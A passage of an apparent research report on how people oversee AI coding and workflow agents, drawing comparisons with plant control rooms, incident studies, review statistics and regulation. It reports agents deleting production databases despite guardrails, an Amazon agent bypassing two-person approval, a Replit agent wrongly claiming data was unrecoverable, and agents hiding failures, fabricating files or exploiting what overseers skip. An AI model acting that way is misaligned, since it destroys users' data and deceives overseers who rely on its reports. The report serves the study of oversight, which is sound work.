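They then tried to repair the 536 failed runs. Changing one suspicious step and continuing from there repaired 20% of them. Three methods that restarted the whole task, with up to three attempts each, repaired at most 7%. Where changing a step did not work, the chosen step may not have been the cause, the correction may have been poor, the model may have been unable to do the task, or there may have been more than one fault.

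Replay could reduce how much an overseer needs to understand beforehand. The manager could correct step 17, then step 11, then step 4, and see which changes help. The manager would still have to recognise a good customer list and think of a plausible correction for each step, which someone who has only read the weekly summaries might not be able to do.

The retailer would also have to prepare for replay before anything went wrong. Luan and colleagues' method requires the outside world to be in the same state as in the original run, or isolated from the replay. By the time the manager notices the failure in September, customers have placed three more weeks of orders, and those orders alone would change the results a live agent gets from the database. So the retailer needs a saved copy of the August tables as well as the trace, and a way to run the third agent without emailing 9,000 people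 again.

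## What people overseeing AI agents notice and do in practice

The retailer's manager noticed the failed August campaign three weeks after the emails went out. People who use coding agents often notice failures late too. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public problem reports about Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In each one, an agent crossed a limit its user thought was in place, or a stop or recovery control failed.

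| When the person noticed | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Before the action began | 0 |
| During the action | 9 |
| After the action, before it had further effects | 5 |
| After damage had occurred | 16 |

The zero is less striking because Yan included only episodes with real consequences, so someone who read a bad command and refused it would not appear in the sample. People are also more likely to report incidents in which they lost something, which probably inflates the 16.

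### Controls with hidden limits

In 17 of the 30 episodes, the control worked as its developers had built it, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent was editing files through shell commands, so it never received the rules, and one command put an invisible character into a text file. The user found out days later, when Git, the program that tracks versions of the project, began treating the file as binary data. By then the backups also contained the corrupted file, so restoring from one brought the damage back.

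Another user turned on a "demo mode" for screen sharing, which silently disabled their permission settings for three days. The tool's diagnostic showed no problem, much as FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed every process running while its alarms were frozen.

A control that the user had understood correctly failed in only three episodes. In one, a Gemini CLI user wrote 14 rules against dangerous commands and confirmed that the tool listed them as active. The agent still twice deleted a branch, which is a separate line of work on the code.

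In five other episodes, people relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it. One person asked the agent to list old files before deleting anything, but it deleted thousands of current notes. The request had no punctuation and was easy to misread, and no confirmation step caught the mistake. In the last five, the user didn't know about something the agent or its software could do, such as copy their sign-in email address into the project's history.

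Most of these users, like the crew at Three Mile Island, had a wrong mental model from the start because the product didn't show them where their rules stopped applying. More programming practice would not have helped them much, but a screen showing which rules were in force might have.

### What stopping an agent leaves behind

Human intervention fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed in another eight. Five people did not try to intervene, and the outcome is unclear in three reports.

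Stopping an agent ends its current step but doesn't undo the earlier ones. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then reversed its changes with a Git command that can also erase a person's unsaved work. It didn't check for unsaved work first. In a Codex case, one part of the software reported an error although another part had already completed the change. The error made a retry look sensible, but the retry duplicated the work.

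Recovery depends on finding out what happened. After two restarts, one Codex user found that their latest conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint was back on the screen with a Continue button. They had already finished that work, so they didn't press the button, which might have repeated steps with real effects.

A related Codex fault made finished work disappear from the displayed history, although the full record was still on disk. The program had stored a usage figure as 82.0, and the code that rebuilt the history could not read decimals. Users worked this out from the published source code, and one of them compiled part of it to test whole numbers and decimals. OpenAI's developers merged a fix, but it did not repair histories that were already stuck, so users edited the saved files by hand. Diagnosing and repairing the fault this way took technical skills that a marketing manager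 would be unlikely to have.

Yan chose these episodes because they were well documented, so the counts can't show how often such failures happen or which product is safest. The last batch of reports still contained new kinds of fault, which suggests that the sample is missing others. One researcher did all the coding, with an AI assistant proposing categories, and skipped a planned consistency check, so the split between 17 hidden limits and three broken controls is uncertain. For example, a user whose documented rules never loaded might reasonably call that a broken control. The causes of individual episodes are better established, because in 18 of them somebody reproduced the problem or confirmed it in the code.

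### Who found the cause of a deleted database

Engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when he realised the agent was destroying the live site, including a database with years of course data. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop meant the automation could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered his data with help from support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In his own published account, he wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both prepare and carry out the changes. His knowledge of his own setup must have helped the diagnosis, since a trace of the deletion alone might not have shown that the laptop was new.

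In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the software company PocketOS's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The company had no time to intervene. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

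Someone at PocketOS then asked the agent what had happened. According to Pignati's *The 9-Second Post-Mortem*, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment and had not checked what its access token allowed. This explanation, like others from agents, is weak evidence, but engineers can check the token's permissions and the location of the backups themselves. The token allowed the deletion, and the backups were attached to the database they were meant to protect. Those two facts are enough to show what needs repair, whatever the agent's reasons were.

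Trusting what an agent says can also make recovery harder. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's production database and told the customer that it could not be rolled back. He recovered the data by hand anyway, according to Fortune (2025). If he had believed the agent, he might not have tried to recover it.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how a company sets up its agent, not only on the model. In one incident, an Amazon agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The incidents come from public databases built largely on media reports, so dramatic failures are probably overrepresented.

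### Does approving less mean watching less?

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If 97% of the commands are harmless, a careful reader should approve about that many, so the figure doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. To find out whether people would catch a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

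Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a program called a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, so having them review what the classifier let through would have helped very little. They might do better if they saw only a few prompts a day, but even early in a session they missed five out of six commands.

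The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so they may have cared less than they would at work. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Anthropic's evidence from real use showed a similar pattern. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and another model graded the harm.

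Many users had already stopped approving every action. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and many of those rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People who let an agent run without approving each action may still be monitoring it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". In relative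 terms, however, interruptions rose nearly as much as automatic approval.

Interruptions would likely increase somewhat even if people watched no more closely, because a user who approves each action can object at the next prompt, while one who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that the person was following the work. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can notice a stuck agent from how long it is taking, without following the work. Claude itself classified the reasons, so these percentages are approximate.

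Experienced users evidently don't all stop monitoring the agent. But nobody counted the failures they missed, so the figures can't show whether they monitor it better than people who approve every step. Researchers could compare the two groups more fairly by planting the same fault in both kinds of session and recording who finds it.

People seem to pay more attention when a decision covers more of the work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Many of those rejections may reflect preferences rather than errors, but they show that people are reading the plans. Fewer approval prompts could improve oversight if they left people more time to review plans, at least for mistakes that appear in the plan.

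### Shortcuts experienced developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, most of them with at least seven years of programming experience. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it run. Some took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble, and one found it better to restart the agent than to correct it midway.

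When reviewing finished work, they used four shortcuts. The first was to treat the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done. This saves a lot of reading, but the reviewer misses any departure from the plan and can miss a mistake that is consistent with it. At the retailer, a plan to "read the customers' orders" would have looked fine, although the agent read only one of the two tables.

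Developers also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests, people could treat the code as "a complete black box". Such tests are hard to write, because an agent that has misunderstood a request may build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

A third shortcut was to skim the agent's summary or the names of the functions it had changed. One developer asked the agent for a diagram of how data moved through a large change. The diagram gives the kind of overview that helped plant operators, but it comes from the system under review.

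Finally, they trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." This is the riskiest shortcut for later diagnosis, because the person who would have to find a fault never understood the code.

The developers used these shortcuts selectively. They let agents work freely on prototypes, but one developer on a larger system read every line because colleagues relied on them to explain it. Close reading is also slow. Another developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size because the agent had written the code. Each time an agent fixes one problem, the reviewer may have to reread everything in case the agent changed something else.

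Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. The interviews also can't show how many errors got past each shortcut. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 other experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code, but 11 preferred to check in only at key milestones.

### Twice as many changes, less human review

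*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to code review when agents write most of the code. It analyses 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted per month.

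| Measure | Before | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company met its target after ten months. Its developers also produced larger changes, so they had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. It is less clear how much of the increase came from AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they could attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to using the tools.

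The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more developers, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before the change, about 11 had no human review. If the percentages apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, those 100 became 310 afterwards, and about 99 had no human review, nine times as many. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work than before, but the amount of code was growing much faster.

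Nevertheless, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after a change written with AI, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if agents had been adding many obvious faults to the company's software, somebody would probably have had to undo more of the agents' work.

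A reversal happens only when someone notices a problem, connects it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. The rate of reversals therefore excludes faults that nobody has found and faults that developers repair with new code. It could stay flat or even fall if people understood the code less well and took longer to find its faults. It also doesn't show whether anyone could explain the code during an outage. Developers learn about parts of a system they did not write partly by reviewing colleagues' work, and the company could lose that knowledge long before any reversal revealed the loss.

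*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a more direct test. In this experiment, people with coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less well, and most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without an agent.

He and colleagues studied one company that was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on AI spending. Public code from AI developers shows a more mixed picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that, throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. For people running fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before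 such tools were in use, so others already reviewed this group's work less.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its code from Zig to Rust, a programming language that automatically prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release Claude model from Anthropic, his employer, to convert 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. The Claude agents added more than a million lines and wrote about 1,300 a minute at their peak.

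Nobody could have read that much in time. Suppose a careful reviewer reads 400 lines of code an hour. The new code would take

1,000,000 / 400 = 2,500 hours,

or more than a year of full-time work. To read it all during the 11 days, at ten hours a day, Sumner would have needed to get through about 9,000 lines an hour, or two and a half every second. One minute of the agents' peak output would have taken him more than three hours.

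He relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million separate checks. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. The agents also had the old program as a detailed standard to match, which most projects lack.

At least two other agents reviewed the code each agent wrote. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found that code that had compiled without an error would free the same memory twice.

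Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, read through the resulting guide, and tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. When he found a fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it rather than correcting the code by hand.

About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a folder began using Git commands that interfered with each other's work. Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid those commands, and later divided the agents among four folders. He could diagnose the problem from the agents' behavior, without reading their code.

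The new version went into wide use, and Willison (2026) found it running inside Claude Code in July. But tests can miss faults in behaviour nobody thought to test. Some of the new code also used Rust's "unsafe" features, which switch off part of the compiler's protection against memory errors.

Sumner was also unusually well prepared to oversee the agents. He had written the first version of Bun himself, over a year and without AI, and he had the agents keep the old structure so that his team could still maintain the program. When something breaks, the team can use its knowledge of the Zig version to decide where to look in the Rust one. An engineer who inherited a million lines that agents had designed from scratch could run the same kinds of tests and reviews, but would have no such knowledge to use when those tests and reviews missed a fault.

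## How far control rooms and AI agent deployments are alike

Differences between the two settings affect how far findings from control rooms apply to people who oversee AI agents. Sumner could test the new version of Bun before releasing it, and he still had the old one. The operators at Toledo had 36 minutes between the first high-level alarm on the fuel gas mix drum and the fire, and the refinery kept running throughout. The last column of the table compares diagnosing a failure in an agent pipeline with diagnosing one in a plant.

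| Feature | Plant or power grid | Agent pipeline | Diagnosis is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before harm | The process keeps changing while the operator thinks | A finished trace stays the same, but a running agent can do damage in seconds | Easier after a run, harder during one |
| Reversibility | Explosions are permanent, though many units can shut down safely | Backups can restore files, but nobody can unsend an email | Easier where good backups exist |
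| Changes to the system | Engineers modify equipment from time to time | Models, instructions, tools and stored memory may change every week | Harder |
| Physical laws | Mass and energy balances hold whatever has broken | Somebody has to invent each check | Harder |
| Systems per overseer | Usually one console with many connected control loops | Often several agents or pipelines doing unrelated work | Harder |
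| Records | Alarm logs and readings, sometimes with gaps | Every message and tool result, if the company saves them | Easier |
| Misleading accounts | An instrument can give a false reading | An agent can write a convincing false explanation of the whole job | Harder |

One difference can outweigh the others, so counting the rows would be misleading. Time may be the most important difference. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of people who supervise machines remotely or supervise several at once. In those studies, the time available to step in was consistently among the best predictors of how well people took over, and it often mattered more than experience. The retailer's manager has until the next Monday to explain a bad run, which could make up for much lost skill. PocketOS had nine seconds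 before its database was gone, so expertise could help only with the recovery.

Reversibility helps in a different way, by letting the overseer repair first and diagnose later. This works best when somebody notices the failure early, because each day of delay gives other people and programs more time to use the bad output, which the overseer then has to trace.

### Agents that change without an update

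Plants change too, as when the flare drum at Milford Haven was modified, but someone has to order the work and carry it out. An agent with a memory can start behaving differently without anyone modifying it. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented practices for testing military systems, point out that testers normally repeat their tests when the software version changes. An agent that has stored new notes still has the same version number, so nothing prompts a new test.

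Their example is a system that maintains a picture of the battlefield from one officer's watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with the original observations, and the officer taking over can't tell which is which. The retailer could have the same problem if its second agent saved a note in August that summer sales are slow. By October, the agent might treat this guess as fact, and the manager would have to look in a trace from two months earlier to find its source.

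Connections between agents are also harder to inspect than connections between units in a plant. An operator can measure the flow in a pipe and compare it with what the pipe was designed to carry. Agents pass each other text, which the sender writes during the run and the receiver interprets. According to Richard and colleagues, an error can gain authority each time an agent relays it. They also cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A manager who rearranges the agents after a failure may therefore be unable to tell whether the change helped.

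### One overseer and many pipelines

A plant operator's console covers hundreds of measurements, but they belong to one connected process, and knowledge of one part helps with the next. Someone who oversees 20 unrelated pipelines has to remember 20 sets of normal results. The time needed is roughly

hours a week = pipelines × failures per pipeline each week × hours per diagnosis.

The experts who labelled failed runs for Zhang and colleagues needed about 27 minutes per run. At that rate, diagnosis alone would take 45 hours a week if each of the 20 pipelines failed five times a week, or nine hours if each failed once.

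Because the overseer has many pipelines, they diagnose 20 failures a week even at the lower rate, far more than a reactor operator meets outside a simulator. Their general skill at searching traces should therefore not fade, though they would know less about any particular pipeline.

### False reports

At both Milford Haven and Three Mile Island, operators believed a false signal about a valve. The other instruments were independent of that signal, and several contradicted it. By contrast, an agent's plan, reasoning and final summary all come from the same model, so they can agree and all be wrong. Independent evidence comes from the record of tool calls and from the outside world, where the overseer can check whether a file exists or a customer received an email.

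Mitchell and colleagues cite tests in which agents hid failures by replacing sources they could not reach, giving unsupported results or making up files. They warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could keep problems there. This is the only row in the table where we can learn almost nothing from the plant, because valves and control-room instruments fail regardless of who is looking.

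On these comparisons, overseeing an agent that can change a live system while the overseer does something else is a lot like working in a control room, and may be worse. The resemblance is much weaker when the agent prepares a draft in a separate copy, records a full trace, and sends nothing until someone approves it. The retailer's pipeline falls between the two, because the manager can take time to study the trace but the emails have already been sent.

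### Oversight that weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the fullest case that the older findings carry over to AI agents. In an August 2026 position paper, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." Users have to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps as an expert, tracking its plan and foreseeing side effects. This requires them to seek evidence and to doubt, but working with the agent gives them less practice at both. As the agent improves, users are also needed less often, so they pay less attention.

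The comparison with a control room depends heavily on their claim that somebody has to judge an agent's actions as they happen. They argue that developers can't list every possible sequence of actions in advance, and that reviewing only the output misses errors. Both points are sound, but a person can also review the intermediate steps afterwards, before the result takes effect. Where a company can arrange that, the overseer doesn't need to keep up with the agent, and the comparison is much weaker.

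The paper's most original claim is that weak oversight can feed back into training. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of their work. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which encourage more skimming. This doesn't happen in a refinery, where a level controller works the same way whether or not operators check it.

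A small invented example shows when the loop would start. Suppose the retailer's first agent can describe a missing file candidly or leave it out of a smooth report. A careful manager approves 90% of candid reports and 40% of smooth ones. A manager who skims approves 60% of candid reports, because a warning looks like unfinished work, and 95% of smooth ones. If a share c of reviews are careful, the approval rates are

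candid: 0.90c + 0.60(1 − c) = 0.60 + 0.30c

smooth: 0.40c + 0.95(1 − c) = 0.95 − 0.55c.

Candid reports win more approvals than reports that hide the problem only if c is above 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. In that case, the approvals correct the agent. Otherwise they reward it for hiding the problem, and the manager sees fewer and fewer problems in the reports to be careful about.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't measure it. It also depends on developers treating an approval as proof of good work. Developers could avoid this by independently checking a sample of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues cite the growing use of ratings from AI models instead of people as a reason not to rely on human feedback as a corrective. But this shift would also weaken the loop, because overseers' approvals would have less influence on training.

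### Can better design keep people effective?

Some people argue that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about the ability to oversee an agent. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new ones gives the adaptation argument some support. But people adapt when they learn of their mistakes, and they can learn little from a failure they hear about three weeks later, or never.

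Others blame poor tools and think better traces and explanations could fix the problem, a view Mitchell and colleagues partly share. The evidence from plants is encouraging, since operators at Nova Chemicals did much better with redesigned displays. Richard and colleagues report that making automation more transparent tends to improve people's awareness and performance, though some displays increase mental load and an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more. They think overseers' mental models remain useful if the system keeps them up to date, and that oversight can work when risky moments are obvious and each person's review load is manageable.

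A third reply is that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues object that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that regulations require oversight now. But the reply is harder to dismiss when put in numbers. Suppose a company's agents fail 100 times a year and its overseers miss 30% of the failures, so 30 get through. If better agents fail ten times a year and their inattentive overseers miss 60%, only six get through, a fifth as many. The company is better off even though its overseers miss twice the share of failures, provided the remaining failures aren't much more serious than the old ones. Bainbridge's argument is about how well people cope with a failure when it happens, so it doesn't show that total harm will rise.

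Mitchell and colleagues don't think oversight is hopeless either. Most of their practical advice is about designing it better:

- The overseer writes down what they expect before seeing the agent's answer. If the retailer's manager had written "about 3,000 lapsed customers" in August, the agent's 9,000 would have stood out.
- The company plants known errors in the agent's output and counts how many the overseer catches.
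- Overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs.
- The person who approves the work doesn't gain from its approval and has no target for how much to approve.

Planted errors are the most useful of these for a company that wants to know whether its oversight works, because approval rates don't measure that. Richard and colleagues observe that approvals rise when a system becomes more reliable and also when people stop reading. The test needs a fair number of planted errors to give a precise result, though. If a manager finds 12 out of 20, the measured detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

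These measures come mainly from research on other kinds of automation, and a few are new proposals. Mitchell and colleagues call for experiments to test them but report none. They also mention early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and they warn that an employer could repurpose data on review times to judge reviewers' performance.

### How reactor operators keep their licences

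US law already requires some of these measures in nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor operator individually under 10 CFR Part 55. According to eCFR's *Subpart F*, a licence covers one facility and expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the company. To keep the licence active, an operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before working independently again.

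Operators also retrain continuously, in cycles of no more than two years, and must pass a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. The rules list 27 kinds of exercise, and operators repeat those that apply to their plant. Twelve are repeated every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. The rest are repeated every two years, including a failed nuclear instrument and a fault in an automatic control system. A plant may use its own programme instead if the NRC approves it.

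Operators must also know about changes to the plant's design and procedures. Under a similar rule, operators at Milford Haven would have learned what their flare drum could no longer do. The NRC has generally inspected retraining programmes every other year, according to its *Oversight Program*.

These rules affect how the evidence on experts should be read. The nuclear crews who found leaks that their procedures did not cover were in regular retraining at the time. Their results show how well people can diagnose failures when their employer keeps them in practice, and may not apply to people without that practice. A licence does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, however. The crew at Three Mile Island also held licences, though under earlier rules, and practising a listed malfunction may not prepare operators for an unlisted one.

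Other control rooms have different rules. Grid operators in North America must be certified under the standards of NERC, which is responsible for the grid's reliability. The operators at Toledo had far less preparation for upsets than the nuclear rules require.

The nuclear rules may also change. The NRC is revising Part 55, according to its *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). As of 1 September, the NRC planned to publish a proposal on 14 September 2026 and a final rule on 31 March 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). New rules for advanced reactors, Part 53, still require an examination at least every 24 months (eCFR). A separate proposal for very small reactors would support autonomous operation, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

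### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

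The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the company that uses the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The company must monitor the system, stop using it if there is reason to think it may present a risk as the Act defines one, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 differs most from Part 55 in what the person has to prove.

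| Requirement | US reactor operator | Overseer of a high-risk AI system in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the person is fit | The NRC, for one facility at a time | The employer |
| Minimum recent practice | 56 or 60 hours a quarter | None stated |
| Tests | Written at least every two years, operating test every year | None stated |
| Practice on failures | Listed malfunctions, yearly or two-yearly | None stated |
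| Records | The person's exams and training, until licence renewal | The machine's logs, for at least six months |

The AI Act covers many kinds of system, from hiring software to power grids, so it could hardly list malfunctions for each. Its requirements concern detection and stopping more than diagnosis. An overseer must be able to detect and address anomalies, but neither article explicitly requires them to find the cause. Stopping an agent may leave work half done, so a "safe state" can be harder to define than for a reactor. The logs would help someone trace a failure, although replaying it may also require the data as it stood at the time, which the rule on logs doesn't cover. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, and it allows exceptions.

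The World Economic Forum argues that the law assumes a stable relationship between the overseer's competence and the machine's ability. It says overseers should have to show that they can override a system and should regularly practise working without it. These requirements would bring the Act closer to Part 55. EU lawmakers have recently moved the other way on training. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

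The same regulation postponed the oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than planned, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The duties apply to a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A shift in an agent's behaviour caused by what it stored in memory may not count as a design change.

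Many agent pipelines will probably fall outside these duties. The stand-alone uses listed in National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Choosing who gets a discount is not on that list, so the retailer would be largely free to decide what its manager needs to know.

Some employers set rules for particular actions. Amazon, for example, requires two people to approve production changes, though an agent got around that requirement. Rules about the overseer's competence seem to be less developed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that companies preparing for the AI Act often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It says they need a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger for stepping in, a way to escalate problems, and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves.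 For the retailer, the trigger could be the number of lapsed customers doubling in a week. That rule would have stopped the August run before the emails went out, but the manager would still have had to work out that 6,000 of those customers were shopping through the app.

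## Whether machines can do the diagnosis instead

A program written to compare the retailer's two order tables could find those 6,000 customers in seconds. If a second machine could diagnose the first one's failures, the overseer might need little understanding of the system. The argument's fifth and last premise is that nothing can make up for the overseer's lack of understanding in this way.

### Ranking the causes of an alarm

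Some alarm software uses a Bayesian network to look for root causes. The network is a map of possible causes and their effects, with a probability attached to each link. The software works out which cause is most likely from the combination of alarms that have sounded.

Suppose a low-flow alarm sounds downstream of a pump, and there are two possible causes. The pump stops in about one shift in 1,000, and the flow meter fails in about four. On this alarm alone, the meter is the more likely culprit, at 80%. Then a low-pressure alarm sounds. A stopped pump triggers that alarm 95% of the time. A failed flow meter doesn't affect the pressure, so the second alarm would have to be a coincidence, with a chance of perhaps 1%. The probability that the pump has stopped is now

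(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.004 × 0.01) ≈ 0.96.

The software has combined two readings, which the crew at Three Mile Island failed to do with the water level and the pressure. But it can only choose among the causes that engineers gave it. If a blocked filter had caused both alarms and the engineers had left filters out of the network, the software would still identify the pump as the cause with 96% confidence. It is therefore least reliable for unfamiliar failures, where operators most need help.

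Process plants hardly use such systems, according to *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). The paper adds that two earlier studies of Bayesian networks as decision aids, one of them on root causes in industrial plants, did not test the networks with people.

### A formaldehyde plant with an AI adviser

The same team ran such a test on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. They split 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23. The first group had plain white alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms coloured by priority, the third also had its procedures on a screen, and the fourth had an AI adviser as well.

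The adviser combined a Bayesian network with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It detected a fault early, warned of the likely consequences and listed the steps to take. The list resembled the ordinary procedure but was much shorter and fitted the current situation.

Every volunteer faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a tank failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared each group with the next, using data from 87 of the volunteers.

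| What the group gained | Two tank faults | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms coloured by priority | Little difference | Fewer people let the reactor overheat |
| Procedures on a screen | Faster response to one of the two faults | No clear benefit |
| AI adviser | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | No significant gain in performance |

The adviser's effect on speed was the clearest result (p < 0.001 for both tank faults), but the adviser did not significantly change the error rate for any of the three faults. The benefit of coloured alarms is less certain (p = 0.034), because that comparison involved 31 statistical tests, and chance alone would make one or two of them look significant.

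The adviser seems to have helped least in the flood, when operators have the least time to think. But this may be because knowing the cause was less useful in that case, not because of the flood itself. Only a worker out in the plant could repair the cooling fault, so the operator's job was to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

None of the three scenarios was designed to make the adviser wrong. The experiment therefore shows that good advice speeds people up, but not whether they would notice bad advice. Most of the participants were also students, who had less knowledge to check the advice against.

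The team measured workload with a standard questionnaire, and situation awareness with self-ratings and questions during the task. The 2024 paper left the effects of the four set-ups on both for later analysis. It reported that people with coloured alarms and paper procedures rated their procedures as slightly more helpful than the other groups did, including the group with the AI adviser. They were not the fastest group on the tank faults.

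### How often AI finds the faulty step

Researchers test automatic failure attribution by giving a program failed traces in which the faulty step is already known and counting how often it names that step. Many use Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. *AgenTracer* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 found the exact step in 31% of the shorter runs and GPT-4.1 in 30%, even when they had the correct answer to the agents' task.

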